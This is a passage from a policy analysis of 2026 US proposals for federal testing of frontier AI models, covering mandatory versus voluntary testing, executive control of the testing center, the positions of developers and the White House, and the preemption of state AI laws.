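Critics also object that the public cannot check the results. This is true of the center's tests of American models since the o1 report, but making tests mandatory would not by itself make the results public. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for classified tests, with reports to the developer and recommendations to Congress, and the NSA is hardly more open than NIST. Of the five proposals, the FRONTIER Act would make the most information public, because large developers would have to publish their annual compliance audits with sensitive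 parts removed. Congress could require publication of test results without making the tests mandatory, or the reverse.

The last main argument is that a president can redirect the testing body at will. Lutnick's new mission for the institute, Burns's removal and the reported halt to publication all support this. A statute would make some of these changes harder, even if testing stayed voluntary.

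An administration that can redirect a voluntary testing body could also redirect a regulator with compulsory powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and an official who wanted to punish a company could do more damage with an emergency order than with a critical report. The bill's expiry dates, hearings and court review are therefore at least as important as the compulsory powers themselves. Anthropic had no comparable process when it received Lutnick's letter in June 2026.

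### Where the developers and the White House stand

OpenAI has supported federal legislation throughout. It endorsed the 2024 House bill, and on September 9, 2026, it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Such rules would not necessarily require government testing, since the FRONTIER Act would set a mandatory national standard without that requirement. National rules could also spare OpenAI from separate state rules, which it had opposed since the fight over California's SB 1047.

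Anthropic also endorsed the 2024 bill. After the export controls, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not go that far, because it gives officials no power to block a model whose developer has cooperated.

The White House opposes a standing testing requirement but has kept the freedom to intervene case by case. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes Order 14409 as preserving a voluntary approach that puts innovation first. According to WLRN, on September 14 Trump answered the executives' calls for restraint by writing that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration had nonetheless taken two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a third model.

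Trump's view will still matter after the Democrats take over Congress in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes to enact a bill Trump vetoes.

Some Republicans already want binding rules, as Hawley's and Lawler's bills show. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed the renamed center in 2025, also backed Hawley's bill. Its president, Brad Carson, called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" in the group's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Other critics think testing is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development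 until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring.

### The center's weakness as an argument about state law

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have failed in Congress before. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to preempt them through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The June 2026 draft differed by proposing that states step back from regulating AI so that the federal government could "establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks".

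Supporters of that bargain see the center's weakness as a reason to preempt state laws. Obernolte and Trahan argued that people's protection from AI should not depend on where they live. A state can demand a safety report, but it can't easily compare a model's answers with classified weapons research. A national body could do so if Congress gave it the money and authority it lacks. Developers might also be more willing to accept the rules if they were promised a single set.

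Opponents can also point out that the center can't require anything of a developer, while California already can. If Congress displaced state laws before a federal regulator was ready, developers would have fewer duties than they have now. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write the main rules and at least a year before a large developer must publish its safety framework, and Trahan's summary mentions no matching delay for preemption. If the bill took effect on January 1, 2027, federal law might not require a framework until 2028. The gap might be smaller if courts decided that the ban on "new" state obligations doesn't cover laws already in force, but the summary identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets.

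The opponents' point about timing seems stronger. Congress has considered bills to authorize the center since 2024 without passing one, so there is a real risk that a promise to build it up after the states withdraw won't be kept. But state laws are no substitute for federal tests, because they don't give government testers access to unreleased models either. The committee's 29–0 vote for H.R. 9363 also suggests that Congress could strengthen the center without first settling the dispute over state laws.

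By December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. California could then keep any stricter rule while the new regulator became established. Developers would lose much of the benefit of a single national standard. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the change.
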